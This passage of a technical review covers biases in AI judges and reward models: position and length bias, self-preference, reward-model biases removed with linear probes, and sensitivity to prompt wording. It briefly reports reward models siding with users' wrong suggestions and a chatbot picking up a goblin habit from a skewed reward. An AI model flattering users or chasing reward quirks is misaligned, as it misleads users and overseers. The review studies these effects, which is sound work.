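On the $\kappa$ scale, Zhang and colleagues' estimates are about −4.7 for Haiku, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In tests on short factual answers, Xu and colleagues got 0.05, −0.84 and −0.08 for the same models. The two studies roughly agree on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek but differ widely on Haiku.

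### What comparisons can identify

Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds that A wins when it comes first and $\ell_2$ the log-odds that it wins when it comes second. A's total advantage $q$ includes both quality and length, since both stay with the answer when it moves. Swapping changes only the sign of the position term:

$$\ell_1 = q + \kappa, \quad \ell_2 = q - \kappa \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad q = \frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2}, \quad \kappa = \frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{2}$$

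Enough verdicts in both orders determine $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and therefore $\kappa$, whereas verdicts in a single order determine only the sum $q + \kappa$.

Cai and colleagues show that a cycle of comparisons can identify the position term without swapping every pair. If A appears before B, B before C and C before A, the three advantages sum to zero, so the log-odds sum to $3\kappa$.

No such trick works for length. An answer's quality and length affect the log-odds only through the sum $s_i = \theta_i + c\,x_i$, which Xu and colleagues call apparent quality. Now take any number $\delta$, add $\delta x_i$ to the quality of every answer and subtract $\delta$ from the length term $c$. The sum for each answer becomes

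$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)\,x_i = s_i$$

The two changes cancel, so the log-odds $s_a - s_b + \kappa$ stay the same for every pair, as do the log-odds in the other order. No number of comparisons can therefore show which $\delta$ is right, because the data determine apparent quality but not how much of it comes from quality and how much from length.

Suppose a long answer beats a short one 73% of the time after correcting for position, which is a lead of 1 in log-odds. The long answer could be better by 1 with an unbiased judge, equally good with a length bonus of 1, or worse by 1 with a length bonus of 2.

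Xu and colleagues checked this on real verdicts by changing $c$, refitting everything else and measuring how well the model fitted the data. In 48 sets of comparisons, the fit stayed the same to four decimal places. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but they contained no more information about $c$. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is well known in psychometrics, but they object that people correct AI judges for length and report the result as if they had measured the bias from the data.

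### When a length correction helps

Software can still estimate $c$, but only by adding an assumption. Xu and colleagues' version assumes that quality and length are unrelated, so it treats any link between length and apparent quality as bias. If longer answers really are better, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve.

In one simulation, the correction helped when the correlation between quality and length was below about 0.45 and did harm above that. In other settings, the turning point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. Both outcomes also occur with real data. On a set of news summaries, human raters also tended to prefer the longer ones, and after the correction the ranking found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. The LLMBar test includes pairs in which the worse answer looks more attractive. On one group of these pairs, correcting GPT-4o-mini for length and formatting raised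 its agreement with human labels from 58% to 86%. That correction used the human labels, so the result shows that the judge's preference was misplaced, but not that it could have been removed without labels.

For their main test, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set. They added empty, authoritative-sounding phrases to some answers, regardless of quality, so the correction's assumption held by design. Fifteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders. Recall is the share of the five correct answers ranked in the top five.

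| Judge | Length term | Position term | Recall, uncorrected | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 1.45 | 1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
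| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | −0.98 | 1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five judges with the largest length terms. Only Llama and Qwen had enough sets of answers for their individual gains to be statistically significant. A simpler method, which subtracts the part of each answer's score that length predicts, did equally well. Taking a majority vote over both orders didn't help, because swapping the order doesn't remove a preference for length.

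The stronger judges did not improve, but seven of them already had perfect recall and could not have. A harder test might reveal a length bias in some of them. The evidence is also limited, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each judged only one set.

A judge with a small length term can still have position bias. With a position term of 1.36, Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. It still ranked the answers perfectly because it judged every pair in both orders.

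With equal content, GPT-4o-mini always chose the elaborated answer, and always chose the answer with headings, lists or similar formatting. But it penalised obvious filler, so the bias isn't a preference for length as such. It seems to favour answers that look substantial.

### Trusted labels and two versions of the same content

Xu and colleagues propose two ways to supply the missing information. One uses a few trusted verdicts from people or a stronger judge. The user fits the model with and without the length term, then applies the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted verdicts at least as well as the uncorrected one.

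They tested this rule on 60 sets of comparisons, drawing the trusted verdicts 100 times for each set. With ten or more verdicts, the rule never applied the correction where length was a real sign of quality. But the 6,000 decisions came from only 60 sets, so the true share of sets with such an error could still be as high as 6%.

The rule often missed corrections that would have helped. With 40 trusted verdicts, it applied the correction in 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant. Recall in those cases was 0.76, compared with 0.85 when the correction was always on. The 40 verdicts cost about 14 cents at the stronger judge's prices, ten times as much as the cheap judge's whole evaluation, though the user can spread that cost over several evaluations of the same set.

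The other method has the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same $\theta$, so quality cancels and only length and position remain:

$$\ell_{\text{long first}} = c + \kappa, \qquad \ell_{\text{long second}} = c - \kappa$$

The short version has $x = 0$ and the long one has $x = 1$. If the long version wins 88% of the time when shown first and 73% when shown second, the log-odds are about 2 and 1, so $c$ is about 1.5 and $\kappa$ is about 0.5.

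In experiments with four open models, this design made $c$ identifiable in every set, and more comparisons now gave more information about it. The method requires control over how the answers are written. A company comparing its own drafts has that control, but someone running a leaderboard of other people's models usually doesn't. The method also assumes that the extra words are worthless, which is true of the empty phrases in Xu and colleagues' test, but a longer explanation in a real answer may help the reader. The comparison then measures how much the judge rewards the explanation, and someone still has to decide how much reward it deserves.

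### Self-preference

A judge may also favour answers it wrote. As with length bias, swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this preference, because each answer keeps the same author. If a judge picks its own answers 65% of the time, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Only information about quality from a source other than the judge can distinguish these explanations.

Human votes are one source of such information. Arena (2026) reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a post of 30 September, that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. The figure is relative, so if people chose a model's answers 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. According to Han and Kim's summary, the analysis covered twelve judges and 1,460 English conversations from 2026. Most judges also favoured answers from related models. Even when all twelve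 chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

When judges and voters disagree, the judges aren't necessarily wrong. Only one user votes on each conversation, and that user may have chosen the worse answer. Voters as a group may also care more about style than correctness.

Han and Kim tested whether AI judges favour systems from their own company. The five judges compared answers from nine older systems, so no judge rated its own text. The last column of the table starts with how much more a judge favours its own company's systems than human voters do, then subtracts the average of the same figure for the other companies. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

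| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | System pairs ranked differently from human voters, out of 36 | Preference for own company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 6 | +0.173 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 6 | +0.129 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 2 | −0.136 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 15 | −0.039 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 2 | +0.193 |

Three judges favoured their own company's systems, Haiku disfavoured its own company's, and Luna's result is compatible with no preference. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, favoured Google's systems by 0.152 on the same measure, nearly as much as Google's own Flash-Lite did. Luna, an OpenAI model, favoured Anthropic's systems by 0.360, about twice as much as Anthropic's own Claude Opus did. The apparent preference for a judge's own company may therefore be a preference for a style that judges from other companies also favour.

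Using questions with known answers makes it possible to measure self-preference without depending on human taste. A judge that chooses its own correct answer over another model's wrong one is not showing bias, so the test should focus on cases where the judge prefers its own wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found that even these cases can mislead, because a judge that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge the answers to it, whoever wrote them. A fair test therefore has to check whether the judge would also prefer the same wrong answer from another model. Roytburg and colleagues estimate that accounting for this could reduce the error in measurements of self-preference by 89.6%.

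*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, pairing answers of nearly equal quality so that a more capable judge does not seem biased merely because it writes better answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that, across 20 models, greater capability did not reduce self-preference and was sometimes associated with more of it. This conclusion depends on the matching, since any remaining difference in quality would look like bias.

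Other studies found little self-preference. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revising texts, some of which they had written themselves, to meet checkable instructions. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) trained models to have different characters and had them rate the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Clear criteria might leave less room for self-preference in the revision task, but that wouldn't explain the weak effect for stories, where quality is largely a matter of taste.

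One proposed cause of self-preference is familiarity. A model usually finds its own text predictable (low in perplexity), and judges may favour predictable text whoever wrote it. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer English answers because they find English more predictable. Perplexity correlated only weakly with the judge's preference, at −0.3 to −0.4, or roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. The preference for English also remained when perplexity was equal. The study examined language rather than authorship, so it is only indirect evidence that familiarity can't fully explain self-preference.

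### Replacing the judge

When human votes are unavailable, evaluators often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested how reliable this check is. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis in advance, although they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. Rankings changed more from judge to judge than they had predicted. For example, human voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh out of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth.

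Human votes clearly favored one system in each of 23 pairs. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked that system in 22 pairs and made the same mistake in the other, so agreement between them added no information. Luna gave a clear result for 14 pairs and was right in seven. Requiring Haiku to agree with Luna left eight results, seven of them right. This removed six of Luna's seven errors but left 15 pairs without a result.

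An evaluator without human votes couldn't tell which situation applied, because agreement looks the same in both. Collecting more verdicts from a poorly matched judge also has limited value. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna failed to settle on the human voters' choice in 16 of the 23 pairs. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may partly explain this.

### Biases in reward models

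A reward model scores one answer at a time, so it can't favour the first of two answers, but it can favour an option's position in a multiple-choice question. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa, a smaller language model. When they moved the correct option from A to D, results varied by 2 to 28% between positions. The DeBERTa-based model strongly favoured the last option, and each of the newer models favoured at least one position.

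One test of length bias used school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one of about 170 words, a wrong one of similar length, and the correct one expanded to about 480 words. As in Xu and colleagues' paired design, the two correct answers had the same content but different lengths. DeBERTa favoured the long correct answers. Several newer models favoured short answers, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

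The models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answers reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge, although the hedged one would do a user less harm.

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases with linear probes. For length, they ran the long and short correct answers through the reward model and recorded the activations at the last token, just before the model computes its score. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents length. They then removed this direction from the activations $h$ of every new answer:

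$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the method removes everything along $p$. For example, if the activations are $h = (2, 1)$ and the direction is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $p \cdot h = 2$, so the method subtracts $(1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its product with $p$ is zero, so the score can no longer depend on that direction. The calculation is the same for real activations, which have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

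The table shows the effect of removing the length direction. The correlations are between an answer's length and its score, and the averages ignore whether a model favours long or short answers. RewardBench 2 is a general test of whether reward models give better answers higher scores.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for DeBERTa on RewardBench 2 | 0.611 | 0.067 |
| Average correlation among 64 answers to the same general request | 0.10 | 0.04 |
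| Average correlation among 64 answers to the same mathematics problem | 0.076 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of the top-scoring mathematics answer | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 70.1% | 69.3% |

Removing the direction sharply reduced the bias but hardly improved the choice of answers. It lowered the RewardBench 2 score by less than one point. Fein and colleagues accept a loss of up to five points, which is a generous limit.

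Results for the other biases were mixed. Removing the position direction significantly reduced position bias in three of the five models. Removing the uncertainty direction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five. When the models then scored answers, they still preferred direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on those they had ranked incorrectly.

A related experiment shows the risk of removing too much. Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the level that a model scored highest correlated with the answer's correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one 8-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Removing them at half strength left the second model's correlation unchanged. The directions evidently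 contained mostly bias in the first model but useful information in the second, so developers have to test how strongly to remove them in each model.

The method failed entirely on two biases. One is sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who suggests a wrong answer. On questions the reward models could answer correctly by themselves, they still agreed with the user's wrong suggestion in 24 to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to accept correct suggestions.

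The other is a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took the probability that one of ten language models assigned to each text, subtracted the median for the others, and correlated the difference with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. At that strength, style accounts for 4 to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks texts. A developer who trains a language model with a reward model that favours its style could mistake the higher scores for better answers.

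Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much of a reward model's bias passes to a language model trained with it. Such bias did reach ChatGPT, which picked up a habit of mentioning goblins after a reward favoured creature words.

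## Prompt wording, formatting and the order of examples

The same request can take many forms. A user can rephrase it, write the headings in capitals, replace a colon with a dash, ask for a number instead of a letter, or list the few-shot examples in a different order. If the meaning stays the same, the answer should too. That condition is harder to guarantee than in a swap test. Swapping two résumés leaves every word intact, whereas a paraphrase replaces words and can change the meaning along with them. (Describing one option as the status quo changes how the choice is presented, which the next section covers.)

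### Early findings and contextual calibration

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu et al., 2021) found that reordering the same few examples could take a model's accuracy from near the best of the time to the level of guessing. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) traced such effects to three biases, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) summarises. Models favour the label most of the examples have, the label of the last example, and words common in ordinary text. Moving a negative review to the end of the examples can therefore make the model more likely to label the next review negative.

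Zhao and colleagues' correction, contextual calibration, measures this preference by giving the model an input without content, such as "N/A", after the same instructions and examples. Let $\hat p$ be the label probabilities for a real input and $\hat p_{\text{cf}}$ those for the content-free one. The corrected probabilities are

$$\hat q = \text{softmax}(W\hat p + b), \qquad W = \text{diag}(\hat p_{\text{cf}})^{-1}, \quad b = 0$$

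The matrix $W$ divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. The softmax (the next-token formula from the first section, with $T=1$) doesn't change which label has the highest score. Suppose the content-free input "N/A" gets 0.7 for positive and 0.3 for negative, and a real review gets 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives 0.86 and 1.33, so the predicted label changes from positive to negative.

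PriDe applies the same division to option letters but estimates the model's preference from real questions with their options reordered. Contextual calibration needs only one extra request per prompt, but the user has to repeat it whenever the instructions or examples change. It also assumes that the model's preference is the same when the input is "N/A" as when it is a real review.

Later studies varied the format and wording. FormatSpread (Sclar and colleagues, 2023) changed only separators, capitals and spacing, and found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between equivalent formats, though typical gaps were smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) tested paraphrased prompts on 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks. The paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their rankings. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to wording. Sadrieh cites results by Cao and colleagues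 in which the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for Llama 2's 70B chat model than for the 7B version, and the 70B model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

A gap of 45 or 76 points could mean that the model answered worse, or that the scoring software failed to recognise its answers.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the same tests both with the usual methods, which compare the probabilities of the answer options or match the written answer against a reference, and with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply meant the same as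 the correct answer.

An invented example shows how word matching can penalise a correct synonym. The reference answer to a question about a story is "a retired doctor". With one template, the model replies "a retired doctor" and gets full marks. With another, it replies "a physician who has retired". A common score, F1, combines precision (the share of the reply's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the reply):

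$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Without articles, the second reply has four words, and only "retired" matches. Precision is 1/4 and recall is 1/2, so the score drops from 1 to 1/3 even though the model gave the same answer.

Scoring by option probabilities causes a similar problem, as it did for the chat models whose first token often disagreed with their written answer. Scored this way on ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma-2-9B had an accuracy that ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored its answers instead, its average accuracy was 90% and the standard deviation was only half a point. The results were almost identical with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

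The table shows how consistently the templates ranked the models. The measure is the average Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates give the same ranking. The first three rows compare four open models, the NarrativeQA row compares four models, and the other rows compare all seven. The last column comes from a human check of one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation, usual scoring | Rank correlation, judge model | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
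|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% |

MATH scores were already stable with the usual scoring because its software recognises equivalent formulas. A judge model is therefore not essential if the matching is good enough.

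The other rows show that better scoring doesn't remove all sensitivity. Among four models, swapping two adjacent ones in the ranking lowers the rank correlation to 0.8, so the 0.50 on GPQA means that the ranking often changed by more than one such swap. With all seven models the correlation rises to 0.90, probably because the three commercial models are much stronger and stay on top however the four open ones are ordered.

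Individual answers changed more than average scores. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely moved, yet its result changed at least once on seven of the 50 questions in the human check. On the harder GPQA, it changed on 24. Across all six benchmarks, the result changed on 27% of questions. Hua and colleagues emphasise the other 73% as evidence of stability. With twelve templates, each answer had many chances to change, but random sampling can't explain the changes because the models used greedy decoding.

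Sadrieh measures this difference between averages and single answers. Let $G_{\text{test}}$ be the gap between the best and worst template on a whole test, and $G_{\text{item}}$ the gap on a single question, averaged over all questions. The share of the sensitivity that a comparison of test scores misses is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{G_{\text{test}}}{G_{\text{item}}}$$

Suppose a test has two questions. One template leads to a correct answer only on the first, and another only on the second. Both templates score 50%, so $G_{\text{test}}$ is 0, but $G_{\text{item}}$ is 1 and $\rho$ is 100%. Across 11 test sets and four small to medium-sized models, $\rho$ averaged 54%. It was highest on difficult tasks about logical inference and word meaning, and only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on almost every question. A high $\rho$ doesn't prove that certain templates suit certain questions,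 since random changes in the answers would also cancel out in the totals.

Sadrieh also found that comparing the probabilities of the answer options can hide a model's sensitivity to the template. The gap between the best and worst templates was smaller with that method than when software scored the written answers using Rouge-L. Rouge-L counts matching words, so it could penalise synonyms. This is probably a minor problem here, because most of the test tasks have short, fixed answers, and the models used the required form in the outputs Sadrieh inspected.

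### Do the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 600 school science questions from the easy and hard parts of ARC. Each model reworded the questions for the other, and the answer options stayed the same. Qwen's accuracy fell from 90% to 84% on the easy part and from 89% to 83% on the hard part after the rewording. Mistral's fell from 84% to 74% on the easy part and from 75% to 69% on the hard part.

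These drops are limited evidence against Hua and colleagues. Each model had to answer with a letter, so it could not lose marks for using a synonym, but some paraphrases may have changed the question's meaning. The software checked only that a paraphrase was not empty, differed from the original and was long enough, and Navarro Carranza found paraphrases that added or left out information. If a paraphrase omits the temperature that a question depends on, a wrong answer doesn't show sensitivity to wording.

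All four comparisons showed a loss, though a mere change of wording should help about as often as it hurts. The paraphrasing may have damaged the questions, or the models may have memorised the original questions from training data that didn't include the paraphrases. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. Rerunning the test using only paraphrases that people had checked for accuracy would rule out the first.

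### Judge prompts

Sensitivity to wording is much easier to find when the answer is a rating. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) took established prompts for judging dialogue, question answering, summaries and other texts, and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. For example, "Is the response understandable?" was reworded to ask whether the response is "clear and easy to comprehend". Five judge models then rated the same texts with all the versions.

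The measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. For yes-or-no verdicts that split evenly, $P_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.40 means two versions lead to the same verdict 70% of the time.

Repeating one prompt five times gave an agreement (kappa) of 0.89. Across the rewordings, the results by task and judge average 0.40, although Subasic and colleagues report 0.24 in their summary. Both figures are too low for run-to-run noise to explain. Ten human annotators given the same rewordings reached 0.80.

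Agreement depended on the task, averaging 0.69 when the judges checked whether an answer followed from given evidence but 0.26 when they rated the general quality of a dialogue. Without a definite standard, small differences in wording may determine how strict the judge is. Some of those differences change the meaning of the prompt. For example, a text can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Human raters gave the pairs of prompts an average of 76 out of 100 for asking for the same evaluation. The annotators' higher agreement suggests that differences in meaning don't fully explain the judges' lower agreement.

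Rewording also changed some rankings of the four systems tested. For correctness on SQuAD, a reading test, the order of two systems differed in 43% of comparisons, and two systems swapped first place. For one set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the kappas, since verdicts were more consistent for correctness than for open-ended dialogue. The four systems may have been almost equally good at SQuAD, in which case a few changed verdicts could reorder them.

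The wording hardly affected how well the ratings matched human ones overall. On three datasets, the original prompt's correlation with human ratings was within 0.02 of the best version's. Individual results changed far more than the averages, as in Hua and colleagues' tests.

The evidence on newer judges is limited. Subasic and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-4o with those of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem persists. But agreement between the two models doesn't show how much either model's verdicts change with the wording of the prompt.

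### Open-ended writing and practical decisions

Open-ended writing has no correct answer to keep a model's output stable. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three judge models counted how many of ten features, such as movement and reproduction, differed in kind from those of typical Earth animals. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen wrote by hand five alternatives to the original prompt, "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail."

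The average score was 4.1 with the original prompt and 6.5 with the version that began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth." All ten models scored higher with the second prompt, and Grok 4.7 went from 4.6 to 7.8. The word "organism" is probably the cause, because it also covers plants and microbes. A model that describes something without legs or a head may have understood the request correctly.

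"Describe, in detail, a creature that lives on another planet" is a closer paraphrase. A model's score with this prompt differed from its original score by 0.49 points on average. Each model wrote 30 descriptions for the original and 10 for each alternative, and scores for the original prompt had a typical standard deviation of 1.7 within a model. If the wording made no difference, the expected gap would be

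$$0.8 \times 1.7 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30} + \tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.5$$

where 0.8 is the average size of a normally distributed error in standard deviations. The closest paraphrase therefore had no measurable effect.

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen called two prompts stable if their rank correlation was at least 0.9 and their scores differed by at most one point on average. Only one of the 15 pairs met both criteria, but this exaggerates the sensitivity to wording, since some pairs differ in meaning and having only ten descriptions per model makes the results noisy. The median difference of 1.21 is still about twice what chance would produce between two of the alternatives.

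Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, took more care to preserve the meaning. In their test, ProtectionBench, a model chooses which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour when it starts to rain on both. The researchers told Gemini 3.8 Flash to reword all 285 questions but keep every fact, number and option, and the order of the two actions. Two other models checked the results, and the researchers dropped any question that either one rejected, which left 262.

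Rewording lowered how often DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the person or animal by 3.0 points and Kimi K3 by 1.1, and raised it for GLM 5.3 Flash by 2.1. All three 95% intervals include zero, but they don't rule out a modest effect, since GLM's runs from −4.8 to +9.1. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel out in these totals. Still, the result makes it less likely that an accurate paraphrase strongly pushes these models towards one side.

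### Averaging over prompts

A user who needs a reliable verdict can ask for it in several wordings and combine the answers. Subasic and colleagues compared ways of doing this, using five versions of each judging prompt. The table gives the correlation with human ratings.

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Majority verdict, other items dropped | Majority verdict, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
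| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Plain averaging helped on all three datasets. Keeping only the items on which more than half the versions agreed gave the highest figures, but it removed the items that are hardest to judge. For ratings on a scale, only 59% of items had such a majority. When items without a majority were included, the majority method beat plain averaging on only one dataset.

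Part of the gain may come from judging five times rather than from varying the wording. Subasic and colleagues didn't compare their method with five runs of one prompt. Such runs would have been almost identical at the near-zero temperature they used, but five runs at a higher temperature might have done as well. Averaging also can't correct a preference that appears with all five wordings, such as one for longer answers.

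Using five wordings takes five times as many requests as using one. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first verdict would match the majority, and requested more verdicts only when it probably wouldn't. This cut the average to about two requests per item and gave the same decision as using all five wordings in 86% of cases.

### Training on several formats

Training can make a model less sensitive to question format in a single request. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in and open questions, with three paraphrases per format. A model counted as solving a format if it answered at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. The table shows results for GLM4-9B, an open model, on new questions.

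| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Solved as fill-in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 24.8% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 22.6% |
| All formats for a random 30% of questions | 90.4% | 17.0% | 28.0% |
| All formats for the 30% with the least consistent results | 90.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| All formats for every question | 92.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |

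The multiple-choice run used as many training items as the two 30% runs, so the gain came from the variety of formats, not from more training. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, rising from 6.7% to 13.4% in all four formats with full training but only to 6.8% with multiple choice alone.

The formats also differ in difficulty, so sensitivity to format does not explain the whole drop from 76.7% to 12.1%. Random guessing would solve half of the true-or-false items under the two-out-of-three rule, but almost none of the open questions. No model can solve more questions in all four formats than it solves in the hardest one, so the fill-in column gives a fairer comparison. Of the fill-in questions GLM4-9B solved before training, it also solved 49% in every other format. Training on all formats raised this to 60%, and the two 30% mixtures, which use fewer resources, reached 61% and 62%.

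On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate collection of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format.

### Training on several wordings

Sadrieh compared how different wordings of the same question affect a model during training. Each wording produces a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters in Llama3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two wordings pointed in opposite directions. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which reduced their size by about a fifth.

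Prompt-TIES, one of two methods that Sadrieh developed, first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each wording's gradient to zero. Then, for each parameter, it picks the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign. If four wordings give one parameter the values 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4, the ordinary average is 0.2. Prompt-TIES drops the negative value, because the positive values have the larger total, and averages the rest to get 0.4.

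Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks. The study mainly measured how much a model's score on the same question varied between wordings, excluding questions the model never solved. Prompt-TIES and a related method roughly halved this variance in Llama3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B compared with the other training methods. Accuracy fell somewhat on Llama but was the highest of all the methods on Qwen.

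The two 8-billion-parameter models showed no such advantage. They already had less than half the variance of the small ones, and Sadrieh trained them with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Sadrieh attributes the result to LoRA, but only the large models used it, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of model size.

Shuffling all the wordings into the training data gave the best accuracy in three of the four models but did not reliably make answers to the same question more consistent across wordings. Two older methods that reward similar outputs or similar activations for different wordings rarely did better than this mixture. Prompt-TIES did little to improve results with the worst wording on a whole test, and on one question that Sadrieh inspected, the model gave the same wrong answer to every wording.

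### Reporting results over several prompts

Because none of these corrections removes the effect, a benchmark should test several wordings. Its developers should choose the wordings before seeing any results and have people check that they all describe the same task. A dozen may be enough, since Hua and colleagues got nearly the same spread and ranking consistency on ARC-Challenge from 12 templates as from over 100.

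Choosing the prompt wording after seeing the results inflates the score. If a model's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings, the best score from 12 wordings will be about 3.3 points above the average by luck alone. The average is the better main figure to report, along with the standard deviation and the worst score.

Averaging scores across prompts makes sense only when the prompts ask for the same thing. AlienBench's overall score covers six prompts, but one asks for a creature as different from Earth life as possible and another adds oceans of ammonia. GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6 on the maximum-difference prompt and 3.1 on the plain request. Its overall score of 4.4 combines different tasks, so the separate scores are more informative.

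The report should also give the flip rate across wordings and, for comparison, that for one repeated prompt. Developers should check a sample of the scoring by hand, including answers that software marked wrong under one wording and right under another.

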